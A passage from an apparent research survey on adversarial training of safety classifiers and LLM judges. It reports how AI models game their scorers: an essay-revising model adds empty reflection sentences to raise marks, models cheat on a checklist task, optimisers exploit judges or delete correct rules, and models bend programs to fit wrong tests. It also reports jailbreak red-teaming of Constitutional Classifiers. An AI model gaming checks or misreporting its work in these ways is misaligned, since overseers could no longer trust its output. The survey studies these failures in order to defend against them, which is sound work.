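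But this prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website, too much for practical use. Sharma and colleagues then trained an improved version for the same subject matter, which refused 1.74%. It also stopped more of the attacks in a sample from the red-teaming programme than the prototype, but those attacks were not aimed at the new version, so the comparison somewhat overstates its advantage.

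A further version covered only chemical weapons. On 10,000 machine-generated attacks, the classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 sampled conversations, and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. The false alarms were concentrated on topics close to chemical weapons. The classifiers blocked 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, but only 1.5% of those in the easier MMLU.

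Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a public demonstration in February 2025 in which people attacked the practical system. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. They could adapt their attacks throughout, while the classifiers stayed the same. No one succeeded in the first five days. Four people then got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a method that Anthropic judged universal.

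*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) kept the synthetic training data but changed what the classifier reads and how it runs. An "exchange" classifier reads each reply together with the request. In the next system, a small classifier screens all the traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one. In the final system, a *linear probe* does the first screening. It computes a weighted sum of numbers that the chatbot already produces while writing its reply, so it adds almost no computation.

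| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Refusals on ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

A serious weakness here means an attack that gets reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The final system costs about a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier, and Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. Nobody in the bounty programme found one for the previous system in the table either, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

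The new system clearly uses less compute, but the other improvements are less certain. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. But they measured a rate of 0.073% for a first-generation system themselves, so most of that difference does not come from the new design. The final system's robustness figure is based on one weakness found in 198,000 attempts. At the first generation's rate, red-teamers would be expected to find 3.7, and would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The questions and the rewards for red-teamers also changed between some of the tests.

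### People who revise the list

In Constitutional Classifiers, feedback reaches the generator through people. Sharma and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that they could reduce false alarms by looking at what an earlier classifier had wrongly blocked, adding those subjects to the list of harmless categories and retraining. They also advise revising the constitution regularly as tests expose weaknesses. These changes serve the same purpose as a prompt update, but they happen between versions of the system rather than in every round.

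A person can recognise that fifty mistakes have one cause and write a single line that covers them all, whereas O'Neill and colleagues' adversary had only a list of individual successes. But people can only write categories for weaknesses they have noticed, and they are much slower than a program.

Some attacks probably reach the judge more directly, through its training data. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probes on attacks from red-teamers whose conversations were not in the training data, which implies that other red-teamers' conversations were. Neither paper measures how much any of this feedback contributed. Park and colleagues tested AdStyle without its score history, but nobody has published a similar comparison for Constitutional Classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using automated red teaming to improve the training data in future.

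### When the judge learns the generator's style

In co-adaptation, a generator may learn to exploit its classifier, or a classifier may learn to recognize its generator's style instead of what the label means. The second problem can occur even if the generator receives no feedback, as long as its style correlates with the label. This happened in SWAG, where a language model wrote all of the wrong endings and none of the right ones.

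Constitutional Classifiers largely avoid that arrangement because the same model writes both the harmful and the harmless examples. A small correlation between authorship and label remains, since the extra text from contractors is all harmless, which makes human style slight evidence of harmlessness. This could make the input classifier a little too likely to pass requests from human attackers. The output classifier is less affected because the replies it sees in use also come from a language model. The red-teaming results suggest that any such effect is small, because the attackers were people and most of their attempts failed.

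Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, studied a shortcut other than style, called lexical overlap. A model that classifies whether a second sentence follows from a first can do quite well by answering "yes" whenever the second uses only words from the first. The rule fails on pairs such as "The nurse called the plumber" and "The plumber called the nurse". Zhang and Pavlick expected training on synthetic data to make models rely more on this shortcut, because a generator that has learned it might write examples that fit it.

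They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-2-7B to write labelled sentence pairs in the style of MNLI, then froze it and used it to generate about 1.8 million pairs. They took six classifiers, already trained on anything from none to all of the available human-written examples, and trained each further on either synthetic or human-written pairs. They measured the shortcut with HANS, a test built from pairs on which such rules fail.

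The results mostly went against their expectation. They had predicted that accuracy on ordinary questions would rise while accuracy on HANS fell, but this happened for only one of the six starting points. The classifier that started with all the human-written data also lost accuracy on HANS, but not steadily as the amount of synthetic data grew. Still, the worry had some basis, because in most settings synthetic data helped less than human-written data on HANS, or harmed more.

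The composition of the data may explain why the effect was so small. Complete overlap was more than twice as common in the synthetic pairs as in the human-written ones, but it was more common under every label. Zhang and Pavlick's counts imply that, with equal numbers of each label, the answer to an overlapping pair was "yes" about 90% of the time in the human-written data and 91% in the synthetic data. The generator had copied the shortcut from its training data without making it much more reliable. When Zhang and Pavlick selected synthetic pairs so that overlap always meant "yes", accuracy on the overlapping pairs whose answer was "no" fell towards zero.

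An adversarial loop would also select its examples, but in a different direction. If a judge relies on overlap, the pairs that fool it include overlapping ones whose answer is "no", and training on those with correct labels should weaken the shortcut. The loop is more likely to create new shortcuts from features that its successful examples happen to share, and an experiment with randomly sampled synthetic data can't measure that risk.

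There is more direct evidence that classifiers pick up traces of synthetic text. In *Synthetic Artifact Auditing*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to tell from a classifier's answers whether its training data had included text from a language model. They tested classifiers for film reviews, news topics and spam. In the simplest version of their method, an auditor sends the classifier 200 texts, averages the probability it gives to the correct labels, and compares this average with a threshold set using other classifiers whose training data are known. Classifiers trained on synthetic text were more confident about synthetic text than those trained on real text, and the method told the two kinds apart with an average accuracy of 0.868.

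Any classifier tends to be more confident on text that resembles its training data, so its scores on the generator's own text can be a poor guide to how it will score other writers' text. Higher confidence doesn't mean that these classifiers learned style in place of meaning, since a classifier can respond to a generator's phrasing and still classify the content correctly. The problem especially affects thresholds, because a cut-off that works well on synthetic examples may be wrong for human ones. Sharma and colleagues limited false alarms partly by testing on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, which protects ordinary users from this error. But they chose among the permitted thresholds by how many machine-generated attacks each one caught, so the calibration for catching attacks still depended on synthetic text.

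## Essay editing: how a frozen model comes to exploit its judge

A classifier can adapt to its generator by learning the generator's style. A generator that receives feedback can also adapt, by learning what raises its score whether or not its work improves. Researchers call this *reward hacking* and have mostly studied it in models whose weights change during training. *In-context reward hacking* occurs in a frozen model, where only the text in the prompt changes, as with O'Neill and colleagues' adversary.

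### Six versions of an essay

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one copy of a language model revise an essay while another copy scored it. They call the second copy a judge, but "scorer" is clearer here because nobody trains it.

Pan and colleagues started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. One copy of a language model acted as the scorer and another copy of the same model as the author, and both received the same rubric, which covered criteria including style, depth and grammar. The scorer wrote comments and gave marks from 1 to 10, the author rewrote the essay in response, and the new version went back to the scorer. Each series had five revisions and therefore six versions of the essay. Each role could see either one or three earlier rounds of the exchange, so there were four settings and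 92 series per model. Pan and colleagues ran the experiment with GPT-3.5 and again with GPT-4.

They compared this *online* scorer's marks with two other sets. One came from an *offline* scorer, which used the same model and rubric but saw one essay at a time, without the conversation, and had no influence on the revisions. The other came from 23 people with a background in the humanities. Three of them marked each essay, and nobody saw two versions from the same series.

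With GPT-3.5, the online scorer and the human raters gave the original essays similar marks. The online marks then rose and levelled off well above the human ones, while the human marks fell at the last revision. The two sets of marks agreed only on grammar and punctuation, which kept improving. On everything else, the human marks stopped rising after one revision or declined over the last few. GPT-4's online marks were also too high, but the human marks rose in the later revisions, so both sets moved in the same direction.

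### What the author learned to write

Pan and colleagues plot the average marks without listing them, but they print one GPT-3.5 series in full. Its online marks were:

| Version | Style | Depth | Details | Originality | Conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| 2 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 5 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

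In the essay, a student's choral speaking team fails to turn up for practice, and the student learns to inspire people instead of ordering them about. The feedback on version 1 was to add more reflection on how this experience had shaped the student's leadership. GPT-3.5 added two sentences saying that it had, but they contained no new event or idea. The mark for depth rose from 7 to 9.

Later comments called for the strategies the student had used to build trust and for more on the student's philosophy of leadership. GPT-3.5 didn't add any strategies. It added a sentence calling the experience "the foundation of my leadership philosophy" and another similar one. It also deleted the line revealing that the team had reached the top three, the result the story had been building toward. The marks for style, depth and details each rose by a point.

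The scorer's comments go into the model's prompt, the model repeats their wording in its next draft, and the scorer then accepts that wording as the requested change. Adding a sentence about reflection is much easier than reflecting, and the scorer did not distinguish between the two.

Some of the movement in the table is noise, though. Versions 2 and 3 are identical, yet the mark for details fell from 9 to 7, so the later one-point gains mean little. The initial rise of two to four points on every item is harder to dismiss as noise.

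### Why the marks rose

The offline scorer's marks stayed close to the human ones, which suggests that the inflation came from the conversation more than from the essays. Pan and colleagues suspect that the author and the scorer share misreadings of the rubric because they are the same model, but in that case the offline scorer should have overrated the essays too.

The comparison of contexts partly supports this. The gap between online and human marks was obvious when both roles were given the same number of earlier rounds, and it was larger with three rounds than with one. When the two roles were given different numbers of rounds, the gap was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues conclude that sharing a context matters more than its length. However, the scorer showed no significant inflation when it was given three rounds and the author one, even though three rounds of conversation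 could have influenced its marks. With 23 essays per setting, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate gap, so the role of shared context is less certain than the inflation itself.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence that a scorer's history affects its marks. Eight models marked 20 fixed texts out of 5. In one condition, the prompt also described the text as a revision and gave an earlier mark, which was really a random number below 4. Seven of the eight models then gave lower marks on average. GPT-4.1's fell by 0.41 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 0.71. This effect cannot explain the rise in the essay marks, because an earlier, lower mark would have held the new one down. A more likely cause is that the scorer's context contained its own requests followed by an apparent attempt to meet them.

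A fine-tuned classifier that reads each text by itself can't be swayed by such a conversation, so that part of the result should not carry over to the frozen-adversary design unless a language model with access to the history supplies the labels. The adversary can still search for whatever scores well.

### Searching with only a reward

A frozen model can search for a higher reward with much less guidance than the author model received in Pan and colleagues' study. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) gave models tasks in which only cheating earned a high reward. In one task, a user asks the model to confirm that a checklist is complete before an expensive experiment, but some items are not done. After an honest attempt, the model saw its low reward, was told to reflect on how to do better, and tried again in the same context.

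On this task, gpt-4o-mini never cheated in 10,000 separate attempts, but it did in 2% of 512 series of attempts with reflection. Three stronger models also cheated far more often with reflection, one of them in up to 97% of series. The more capable models generally cheated sooner and more often, the opposite of what happened with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on essays. Capability probably helps a model both find exploits and resist them as a scorer, so neither result gives a general rule.

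These tasks provide little evidence about how often models cheat when honest work could also succeed. But an adversary is in a similar position by design, because it receives no reward unless its text gets past the judge.

Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, tested something closer to a prompt update, using GEPA to rewrite the instructions of a frozen Qwen3-30B-A3B against flawed scorers. One task was to link two words through a chain of common phrases and then list every reason each link might be invalid. A language model graded the links after reading the whole answer, so the model could score higher by leaving out the criticism. Across the three tasks, the updates generally raised the reward and lowered the quality the reward was supposed to measure.

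The models that proposed new instructions seemed to avoid suggesting tricks, and Biddulph and Carroll explicitly asked them for tricks in most runs, including the runs that produced this result. The experiment therefore shows that a prompt can contain an exploit, but not how often an ordinary search would find one.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a report on automated contract review, describes an optimiser that found a way to exploit its judge without being told to look for one. It rewrote an agent's instructions so that every explanation opened with stock phrases full of words the judge rewarded. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent became no better at finding defects. The figures come from single runs on small sets of cases, but a change of that size is hard to attribute to chance.

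### Programs that satisfy wrong tests

Newer models also follow faulty feedback. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025, on a set of 184 programming problems. For each problem, the researchers swapped the expected outputs of two tests, so that a correct program would fail both. After every attempt, the model saw one test that its program had failed and could revise the program. Separate hidden, correct tests measured whether the program worked.

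| Programs that passed the hidden tests | First attempt | After 1 revision | After 8 revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 68.9% | 60.5% | 51.2% |
| **GPT-5** | 82.4% | 71.4% | 78.1% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved as it revised with correct tests, but kept accumulating errors with the swapped ones. GPT-5's score moved up and down because it tended to change a program to fit a wrong test, then undo the change when a correct test failed. More capable models have come out since, and the experiment cannot show whether they resist wrong tests better.

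One of the problems was to test whether a number is prime. The faulty feedback treated 0 as prime and 2 as not prime, and the model wrote a program that did the same, with comments attributing the changes to the feedback. Such special cases are easy to spot but were fairly rare. For most of the models that Chen and colleagues tested, in 40–70% of the errors the program had come to solve a different problem.

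This is arguably misplaced trust more than exploitation, since nobody told the models that a test might be wrong. But the effect on a training loop is much the same, because the output moves towards the errors in the measure.

### When the judge trains between rounds

In all these experiments the scorer stays the same, so an exploit keeps working once the model has found it. A judge that trains between rounds can learn to recognise the exploit, provided the labeller labels the adversary's successes correctly. O'Neill and colleagues observed this as a fall in the fooling rate from one version of ada to the next.

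The adversary may then replace the exploit with another. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) reports an example, though its judge was not fine-tuned. A small language model scored another model that was being trained to write realistic conversation. The trained model learned to write overlong replies and repeat earlier lines. Filters and a length-based reward stopped some of these tricks but led to others. All of the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model that had played no part in the training.

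Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) observed replacement on a larger scale in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They trained a model to maximise its score under simulated regulations. Whenever the model exploited a loophole, they added a rule against it to the prompt, and the model then exploited subtler ones. They report that the process did not settle.

They also gave frozen models the same number of attempts at 32 sets of real regulations with known loopholes. A frozen model that saw the growing list of rules found 42.8% of the loopholes, one that made each attempt independently found 53.8%, and the trained model found 61.3%. So a frozen model can move on from a closed loophole, but here the feedback seems to have narrowed its search. It seems safe to infer from these cases that a frozen adversary will find new exploits when fine-tuning the judge closes its old ones, as long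 as the judge has other weaknesses the adversary can find.

An exploit can also enter the training data if the labeller shares the judge's weakness or has one of its own. Wahi observed a version of this in which the optimiser changed an agent's prompt but not any weights. A bug in the data import had labelled some contracts as compliant when they lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly flagged the missing clauses, the scorer counted this as a mistake, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the prompt.

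A judge that trains on an adaptive adversary's texts would learn the labeller's error, though this is again an inference. The problem would be hard to notice, because a judge that has learned the error agrees with the labeller, and so the fooling rate falls. A cross-play matrix would also show an improvement if the same labeller supplied its labels.

### How many successes are labelling errors?

The danger grows as the judge improves. Suppose the judge errs on a fraction *e*_J of texts and the labeller on a fraction *e*_L, independently of each other. With two classes, they disagree exactly when one of them is wrong and the other is right. The share of disagreements in which the labeller is the one at fault is

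$$\frac{e_L(1-e_J)}{e_L(1-e_J)+e_J(1-e_L)}$$

For 10,000 texts and a labeller that errs on 2% of them, this gives:

| Judge's error rate | Disagreements where the judge is wrong | Disagreements where the labeller is wrong | Labeller's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 980 | 180 | 16% |
| 5% | 490 | 190 | 28% |
| 2% | 196 | 196 | 50% |
| 0.5% | 49 | 199 | 80% |

The judge makes fewer mistakes for the adversary to find in the last row than in the first, so most of the adversary's apparent successes are now labelling errors, even though the labeller is no worse.

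If the texts were a random sample, 2% of the training labels would be wrong in every row, and the judge could probably tolerate that. But the operators update the prompt to request more texts like the adversary's successes. When four in five of those successes are labelling errors, the adversary receives mostly examples of what confuses the labeller. The share of wrong labels can then rise above 2% from round to round, and it rises further if the operators train only on the disagreements.

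On the classified-ads site, the moderator might mistake a harmless post about clearing out a bathroom for a disguised offer of medicines. The judge correctly passes the post, but the program records a success for the adversary and then prompts it for similar posts. If the moderator repeats the mistake on those, the judge learns to flag harmless posts about clearing out bathrooms.

O'Neill and colleagues' score counts only disagreements in which the label is positive and the judge passes the text. The share of these caused by labeller error depends on how many of the texts are really positive. With the error rates in the last row, that share is 80% if half the texts are positive, 31% if nine in ten are, and 97% if one in ten is. An adversary that starts copying harmless texts therefore makes the problem worse for itself in the next round, because fewer of its texts are really positive.

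The calculation optimistically assumes that the judge's and labeller's errors are independent. If the judge's 50 mistakes in the last row were all on texts that the labeller also got wrong, the labeller would be wrong in all 150 remaining disagreements. It also matters whether the labeller's errors follow a pattern. An adversary can imitate a type of text that a moderator regularly misreads, but imitating texts that the moderator misread by chance would not produce more errors.

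An error rate of 2% is also low for difficult texts. Biddulph and Carroll had two people check a sample of their automatic labels, and they agreed with each other on 93%. Liu and colleagues' annotators agreed on 83%. If the people in each pair were equally accurate and erred independently, each was wrong about 4% of the time in the first case and 9% in the second.

### Remedies

The most obvious remedy is to add a second labeller, which helps considerably if the two labellers' errors are independent. Suppose the operators keep only the texts on which both labellers agree, each labeller errs on 2% of texts, and the judge errs on 0.5%. In 10,000 texts, the labellers would jointly contradict the judge about 52 times and be wrong in only 4 of those cases, or 8%, compared with 80% for a single labeller. But if the labellers shared half of their errors, they would be wrong in about two thirds of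 their disagreements with the judge.

Two copies of one language model are therefore a poor choice as labellers. The dialogue experiment suggests using a different, stronger model, since the tricks that worked on the small scorer transferred badly to Claude Opus 4.5. Pairing a language model with a person might work even better. The texts on which the labellers disagree are worth keeping, because many will lie near the boundary between the classes. A third person could decide their labels.

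Giving each labeller a separate context takes almost no extra effort. A labeller should see the text and the definition of the forbidden class, but not the adversary's prompt, the judge's verdict or earlier labels. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested the effect of showing a model an earlier label, using real classification data with human labels. Including a wrong label in the prompt blocked 48% of the corrections that the model would have made and turned 10% of its correct answers into wrong ones. Warning the model to ignore the earlier label did not remove the effect. A second labeller that can see the first one's answer is therefore a much weaker check than one that labels independently.

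Hiding the scores from the adversary gives only limited protection. Withholding written explanations makes sense, since the author model in Pan and colleagues' study copied their wording. But McKee-Reid and colleagues' models needed only a number, and an adversary can learn even from a list of successes without numbers, because the choice of examples conveys information. HellaSwag's generator received no feedback, yet selection alone gathered mislabelled endings. Hiding everything, including which texts succeeded, would end the exploitation only because the adversary could no longer adapt, leaving the operators with an ordinary fixed generator.

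Chen and colleagues tried a remedy that trains the generator, a small model, on examples with deliberately wrong feedback. After eight revisions, 50.5% of its programs worked, compared with 41.4% without this training. The remedy changes the generator's weights, so it can't be used on a frozen adversary.

One advantage of a frozen adversary is that everything it has learned is in its prompt, where people can read it. Biddulph and Carroll found that prompts that produced frequent reward hacking usually described the trick in plain language. Deleting those passages reduced the hacking and raised the true quality of the answers. A list of past successes doesn't describe a strategy, but a moderator who reads thirty of them in a row may well notice that most are about bathrooms and contain no offer.

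Checking disagreements by hand is the most direct remedy, and it takes less work as the judge improves. In the last row of the table, the judge and the labeller disagree on 248 of 10,000 texts, and one person could read those 248 in a day or two. That person should not know which verdict came from the judge and which from the labeller, and should finish before the disputed texts enter the training data or the adversary's prompt.

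This check cannot find errors that the judge and the labeller share, so the operators also need to read some texts on which the two agree. If 1% of those texts have wrong labels, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one error. Wahi noticed that one contract case had an official answer so absurd that no competent agent would give it, and used the case as a more targeted check. Agents that "passed" it turned out to have read the answers from stored files. Operators could keep a set of harmless posts that their moderator tends to misread, and never use them for training. Several people would check the labels. If the judge starts to flag those posts, it has probably learned the moderator's mistake.

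## DuoGuard, AdvGame and Self-RedTeam: what training the adversary's weights changes

An adversary that learns only through its prompt is limited to what fits in the prompt. Training its weights removes that limit, but it requires a second training run, and the strategies the adversary learns can no longer be read as text. Four recent projects train the adversary's weights, and their comparisons give some idea of what is lost by freezing them.

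Of the four projects, only DuoGuard, from *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, trains a classifier. The other three train a chat model to resist attacks. They are AdvGame, from *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026); Self-RedTeam, from *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026); and the project in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), which measures how varied a trained adversary's attacks remain.

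| Project | What learns to resist attacks | The adversary |
|---|---|---|
| DuoGuard | A classifier with 0.5 billion weights | A separate model with 8 billion weights |
| AdvGame | A chat model with 7 or 8 billion weights | A separate model of the same size |
| Self-RedTeam | A chat model with 3 to 14 billion weights | The same model, with a different prompt |
| Tava's experiment | A small chat model, Phi-4-mini | A separate model with 14 billion weights |

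A chat model under attack, or *defender*, has a harder job than a classifier because it must also write a suitable reply. Results for defenders are therefore only indirect evidence about classifiers.

### DuoGuard's two updates

DuoGuard screens text in English, French, German and Spanish. Its developers started with about 2.1 million labelled texts, 81% of them in English. The adversary, an uncensored model built on Llama 3.1, receives one of these texts as a seed and writes eight new ones in a chosen language. Each new text keeps the seed's label, as AdStyle's rewrites do.

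Let *s* be the seed, *y* its label and *x* a new text. The judge gives the right label the probability *p_θ*(*y* | *x*), and the adversary writes *x* with probability *p_φ*(*x* | *s*, *y*). In round *t*, the judge's update is ordinary cross-entropy training on the adversary's texts:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\phi_t}}\bigl[-\log p_{\theta}(y \mid x)\bigr]$$

The reward for DuoGuard's adversary on each text is the judge's loss, −log *p_θ*(*y* | *x*). A harmless text that the judge flags therefore earns as much as a harmful one that it passes. This gives the adversary a direct incentive to write harmless texts that look like attacks, for which O'Neill and colleagues' adversary received no reward.

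The adversary learns through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of its own outputs. For each seed, the program pairs a text *x_w* that fooled the judge with a text *x_l* that did not, and minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_{\phi}(x_w \mid s,y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_w \mid s,y)} - \beta \log \frac{p_{\phi}(x_l \mid s,y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_l \mid s,y)}\right)$$

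Here *p*_ref is the adversary before training and *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*). The loss falls when the successful text becomes more likely than the unsuccessful one, relative to their probabilities under *p*_ref. A larger *β* keeps the adversary closer to its original behaviour.

An adversary could win by turning a harmful seed into something harmless. To discourage this, an untrained copy of the adversary rates each text's harmfulness from 1 to 5. A text that the judge misclassifies but that has the wrong rating can be used only as the bad example in a pair, and never enters the judge's training data. This check has the same weakness as AdStyle's, since copies of one model both write and rate the texts. Labelling errors that the check misses also become more concentrated, because the judge trains only on new texts it misclassified.

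### A proof for an adversary that barely moves

DuoGuard's developers prove that the two updates settle. Apart from the penalty for leaving the original model, the players have opposite goals:

$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\phi}}\bigl[-\log p_{\theta}(y \mid x)\bigr] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\phi}\,\Vert\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

*D*_KL measures how far the adversary's distribution of texts has moved from the original. The game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. The best judge for a given adversary reports, for each text, the share of its occurrences that carry each label. The best adversary for a given judge is

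$$p_{\phi}(x \mid s,y) \;\propto\; p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid s,y)\; p_{\theta}(y \mid x)^{-1/\beta}$$

Suppose the original model writes two texts equally often, and the judge gives the right label a probability of 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other. With *β* = 1, the best adversary writes the harder text nine times as often as the easier one. With *β* = 0.01, the ratio is 9^100, so the adversary would write almost only the harder text.

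The proof assumes that both players find their exact best response in every round. It also assumes a finite set of texts, a judge that never gives either label a probability below some *γ*, and an adversary that writes every text with a probability of at least *α*. Another constant, *δ*, is a lower bound on the sum that normalises the adversary's probabilities. Each pair of updates then shrinks the distance to the equilibrium by a constant factor, provided that

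$$\frac{4}{\alpha\,\beta\,\delta\,\gamma^{\,1+1/\beta}} < 1$$

The developers note that a large enough *β* ensures this, but it has to be enormous. With only 100 possible texts, *α* can be at most 0.01. If *γ* is 0.1, *β* must then be at least about 4,000, and an adversary with that *β* can change the relative odds of two texts by less than 0.1%. A language model can write vastly more than 100 texts, so the proof covers only an adversary that is practically frozen.

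The experiments used *β* = 0.01. With the same 100 texts, the left-hand side of the condition would exceed 10¹⁰⁰. Training could still have settled, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it. The procedure used in the experiments also differs from the one in the proof. The judge restarts from its original weights each round and trains on a growing collection of texts, while the adversary takes a limited number of small steps towards its best response.

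### How much came from the untrained generator?

DuoGuard's average F1 score over six English benchmarks was 74.9, compared with 63.4 for LlamaGuard3, a classifier 16 times its size. In German, the scores were 71.9 and 61.3. In English, LlamaGuard3 did better on two benchmarks, and DuoGuard's seed data included the training sets of two others. On the four benchmarks without that advantage, DuoGuard averaged 73.3 and LlamaGuard3 64.1, but the lead depended on RTP-LX, where DuoGuard scored 91.7 and LlamaGuard3 48.5.

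We can learn little about the adversary from these comparisons, because the two classifiers trained on different data. Comparing successive versions of DuoGuard is more relevant. Its scores in French, German and Spanish rose substantially after the first round of synthetic data. According to the developers' algorithm, the adversary wrote that data before its first weight update. The first improvement therefore came from a generator with its original weights and no feedback, while the program selected the texts that the judge got wrong.

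Even that improvement may have come more from the languages of the synthetic texts than from their difficulty. Only 19% of the seed texts were in French, German or Spanish, compared with about 87% of the synthetic texts from the first round. Scores improved again in the second round, after the adversary had been trained, but the developers did not run a second round with the original adversary, so the benefit of training it is unknown.

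The data evidently also helped classifiers other than the one it was selected to fool. The developers used it to train a larger Qwen model and a Llama model, which averaged 76.2 and 75.7 in English, though the original seed data must account for part of those scores.

### AdvGame with the adversary held fixed

AdvGame includes the control that DuoGuard lacks. Its adversary rewrites harmful and harmless requests, the defender responds to them, and a frozen language model, the scorer, compares the results. The adversary wins if it gets the defender to give a useful answer to a harmful request or to avoid answering a harmless one.

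Paulus and colleagues decided against giving the adversary the opposite of the defender's score, because the adversary could then succeed by making the defender write gibberish, which is neither a good answer nor a good refusal. The adversary also loses automatically if its rewrite changes what the request asks for.

The table shows the attack success rate on three sets of harmful prompts, for a defender based on Qwen2.5-7B. Lower is better.

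| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Full AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Adversary held fixed | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Scorer rates each reply separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No averaged weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

Compared with keeping the adversary fixed, training it halved the remaining attack success on WildJailbreak and cut it by about a third on DAN, but made almost no difference on HarmBench. The defender's general usefulness was about the same either way. Relative to the untrained defender, the run with the fixed adversary achieved 87% of the trained-adversary run's reduction in attack success on WildJailbreak, 82% on DAN and nearly all of it on HarmBench. Similarly, most of the improvement in AgentPolicyForge's judge came while the archive stayed fixed.

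However, the fixed adversary never adapted. Paulus and colleagues trained it to produce output in the right format but did nothing to improve its attacks, such as adding past successes to its prompt. The 8.1-point gap on WildJailbreak therefore reflects having no adaptation at all, and a frozen adversary with prompt updates might close part of it. They also report a single figure for each version, without error bars, so the smaller gap on DAN is less certain.

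The defender's gains carry over, at least partly, to attacks other than the adversary it trained against. In PAIR, a language model revises its attack prompt after reading the target's replies. TAP is a related method that explores several revisions at once. PAIR's success rate against the defender fell from 45.0% to 7.2%, and TAP's fell from 48.8% to 10.0%. An attack that uses the defender's gradients to search for nonsense strings still succeeded 25.3% of the time, down from 61.6%. Paulus and colleagues had aimed to defend only against attacks in natural language.

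The Llama version was less successful. Attack success on DAN fell only from 49.3% to 42.0%, while the share of disguised but harmless requests that the defender answered fell from 98.8% to 69.9%. Paulus and colleagues attribute the result to a weaker adversary that could not write enough difficult harmless requests. If so, training the adversary's weights did not make up for this weakness.

### Pairwise scoring and averaged weights

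Two other design choices made more difference than training the adversary. In the full system, the scorer sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. In the ablation, it scores each reply separately, and the program prefers the higher-scoring one. This change raised rewards during training, but attack success on WildJailbreak also rose, from 8.5% to 30.8%. Paulus and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking. They saw a similar warning sign with a smaller scorer, which also gave higher rewards.

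A classifier needs a definite label for every text, so comparing two texts cannot replace the labeller. Comparisons could help with the prompt update, though. Operators could use a scorer to pick the clearer violation from two successful posts, then show that post to the adversary. This would favour real successes over labelling errors.

Removing averaged weights weakened AdvGame's defense the most. AdvGame normally generates both attacks and replies with copies of the two models whose weights are running averages over recent training steps. Without this averaging, attack success on WildJailbreak rose to 49.5%, probably because each model adjusted too strongly to the other's latest changes. But when Paulus and colleagues replaced DPO with GRPO, which works best when the current model generates its own training examples, averaging instead raised attack success from 22.3% to 55.6%.

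A frozen adversary needs no weight averaging, but its behaviour can still change abruptly if the operators replace all the examples in its prompt at once. Replacing only some of them each round would be roughly equivalent to averaging, though nobody has tested that in this setting.

### Self-RedTeam's guarantee

Self-RedTeam gives a theoretical argument against freezing either player. In its idealised game, the adversary sends a prompt and the defender replies. The defender's reward is −1 for an unsafe reply and between 0 and 1 for a safe one. The defender maximises this reward and the adversary minimises it. Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at a Nash equilibrium replies safely to every prompt.

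The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some prompt gets an unsafe reply from the equilibrium defender. An adversary that always sent this prompt would give the defender a payoff of −1, so the equilibrium adversary must do at least as well. But a defender that refused every request would earn at least 0. The equilibrium defender could therefore improve by refusing everything, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

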